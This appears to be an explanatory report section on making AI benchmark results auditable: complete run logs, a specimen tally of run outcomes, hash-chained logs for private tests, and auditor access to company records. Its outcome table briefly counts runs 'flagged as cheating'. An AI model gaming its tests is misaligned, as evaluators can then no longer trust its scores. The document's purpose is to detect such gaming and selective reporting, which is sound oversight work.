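Each run needs its own line in the log, with an identifier, the task and attempt number, the exact model version, the start and end times, the status and the score. If a run is excluded from the reported result, its line also needs the reason and the identifier of any run that replaced it. The harness has to assign the identifier and log it before the run starts, because a run that crashes may leave no record if lines are written only when runs finish.

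For the specimen plan, the totals might be:

| Status | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 1,440 |
| Failed the tests | 409 |
| Ran out of time or tokens | 38 |
| Refused | 9 |
| Flagged as cheating | 12 |
| Replaced after a hosting error | 60 |
| **Started** | **1,968** |
| Never started (23 tasks) | 92 |

An auditor can check these numbers against the published denominator. Subtracting the 60 replaced runs from the 1,968 started leaves 1,908, and adding the 92 that never started gives the planned 2,000. The auditor can also read the 60 error messages to see whether the hosting company or the model caused the crashes.

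Social scientists have used a similar record to find omissions. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes how Franco and colleagues compared published papers with the registered plans and public data of a shared program for survey experiments. About 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The omitted measures were much more likely to have shown negative results.

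Readers can't tell from a run log whether the tasks were sound. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of task reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI reviewed the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 and found about 30% of the tasks broken. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish a verdict for each task, so nobody else can recompute a score without the broken ones.

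### Sealed records for private tests

An evaluator can commit to a plan or a log without publishing it. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To commit to a file, the evaluator publishes its hash and keeps the file private. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to see whether the file has changed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* combined a hash with an embargoed registration, so its plan had a public date before anyone outside could read it.

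For a log, the evaluator can link the lines together:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), line n)

Here H is the hash function and h_n is the fingerprint after line n. Each fingerprint depends on all the lines before it, so deleting line 731 changes every fingerprint from that point on. If an outside body receives the latest fingerprint every hour, the evaluator can't remove a failed run the next day without detection. A plain version history on the evaluator's own computer is weaker because the evaluator can rewrite it.

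Publishing hashes would suit tests such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's composition. Hashes of the questions and the log, published at launch, would have revealed no questions and let an auditor verify the score later.

A dated hash proves only that the log hasn't changed since that date. The evaluator could have entered false results, or hashed several logs and revealed only the one with the best results. Runs on a separate account don't appear in the log, and tests of hidden variants appear only if the log's scope includes them.

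Outside records can expose some runs omitted from the log. Suppose a hosting company bills the evaluator for each run and 5% of the billed runs are missing from the log. An auditor who picks 50 billed runs at random and looks for the matching log entries has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one missing. A developer that runs its own model on its own machines controls both sets of records, so the auditor would also need the computing cluster's usage data.

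### Exploration, new models and leaks

Researchers learn a lot from unplanned tests, and preregistration allows these as long as the researchers label them as unplanned. Nießl and colleagues accept that an evaluator may need to change a performance measure that gives meaningless results, provided the evaluator justifies and documents the change. A developer could also tune its harness freely on practice tasks and register a plan only for the final test.

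New models appear quickly, but most of the specimen plan doesn't depend on the model, so an evaluator can write it once and add a version number for each release. The wait for a new model is also short. Across the four companies that Thomas and colleagues followed, the median wait for the next eligible release was 10.3 days.

Complete logs can leak test questions and, in safety tests, dangerous answers. The evaluator can keep the transcripts sealed for an auditor and publish the counts and a code number for each task. Even code numbers reveal a little, since a developer who sees which tasks its model fails can guess what those tasks have in common. Publishing only the totals and the hash may be safer for a small private test.

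### Whether auditors will see the logs

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Neither measure alone ensures that outsiders will see complete run logs. An auditor could review a company's written procedures without opening its logs, and an embedded evaluator may see only the tests that the company selects.

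To let an auditor check benchmark scores, the terms would have to cover every run started, including abandoned runs and runs on unreleased variants, and the usage records needed to find runs missing from the log. They would also have to give the auditor the right to publish the counts, because the company could otherwise redact them, as Anthropic did with evidence in METR's assessment.
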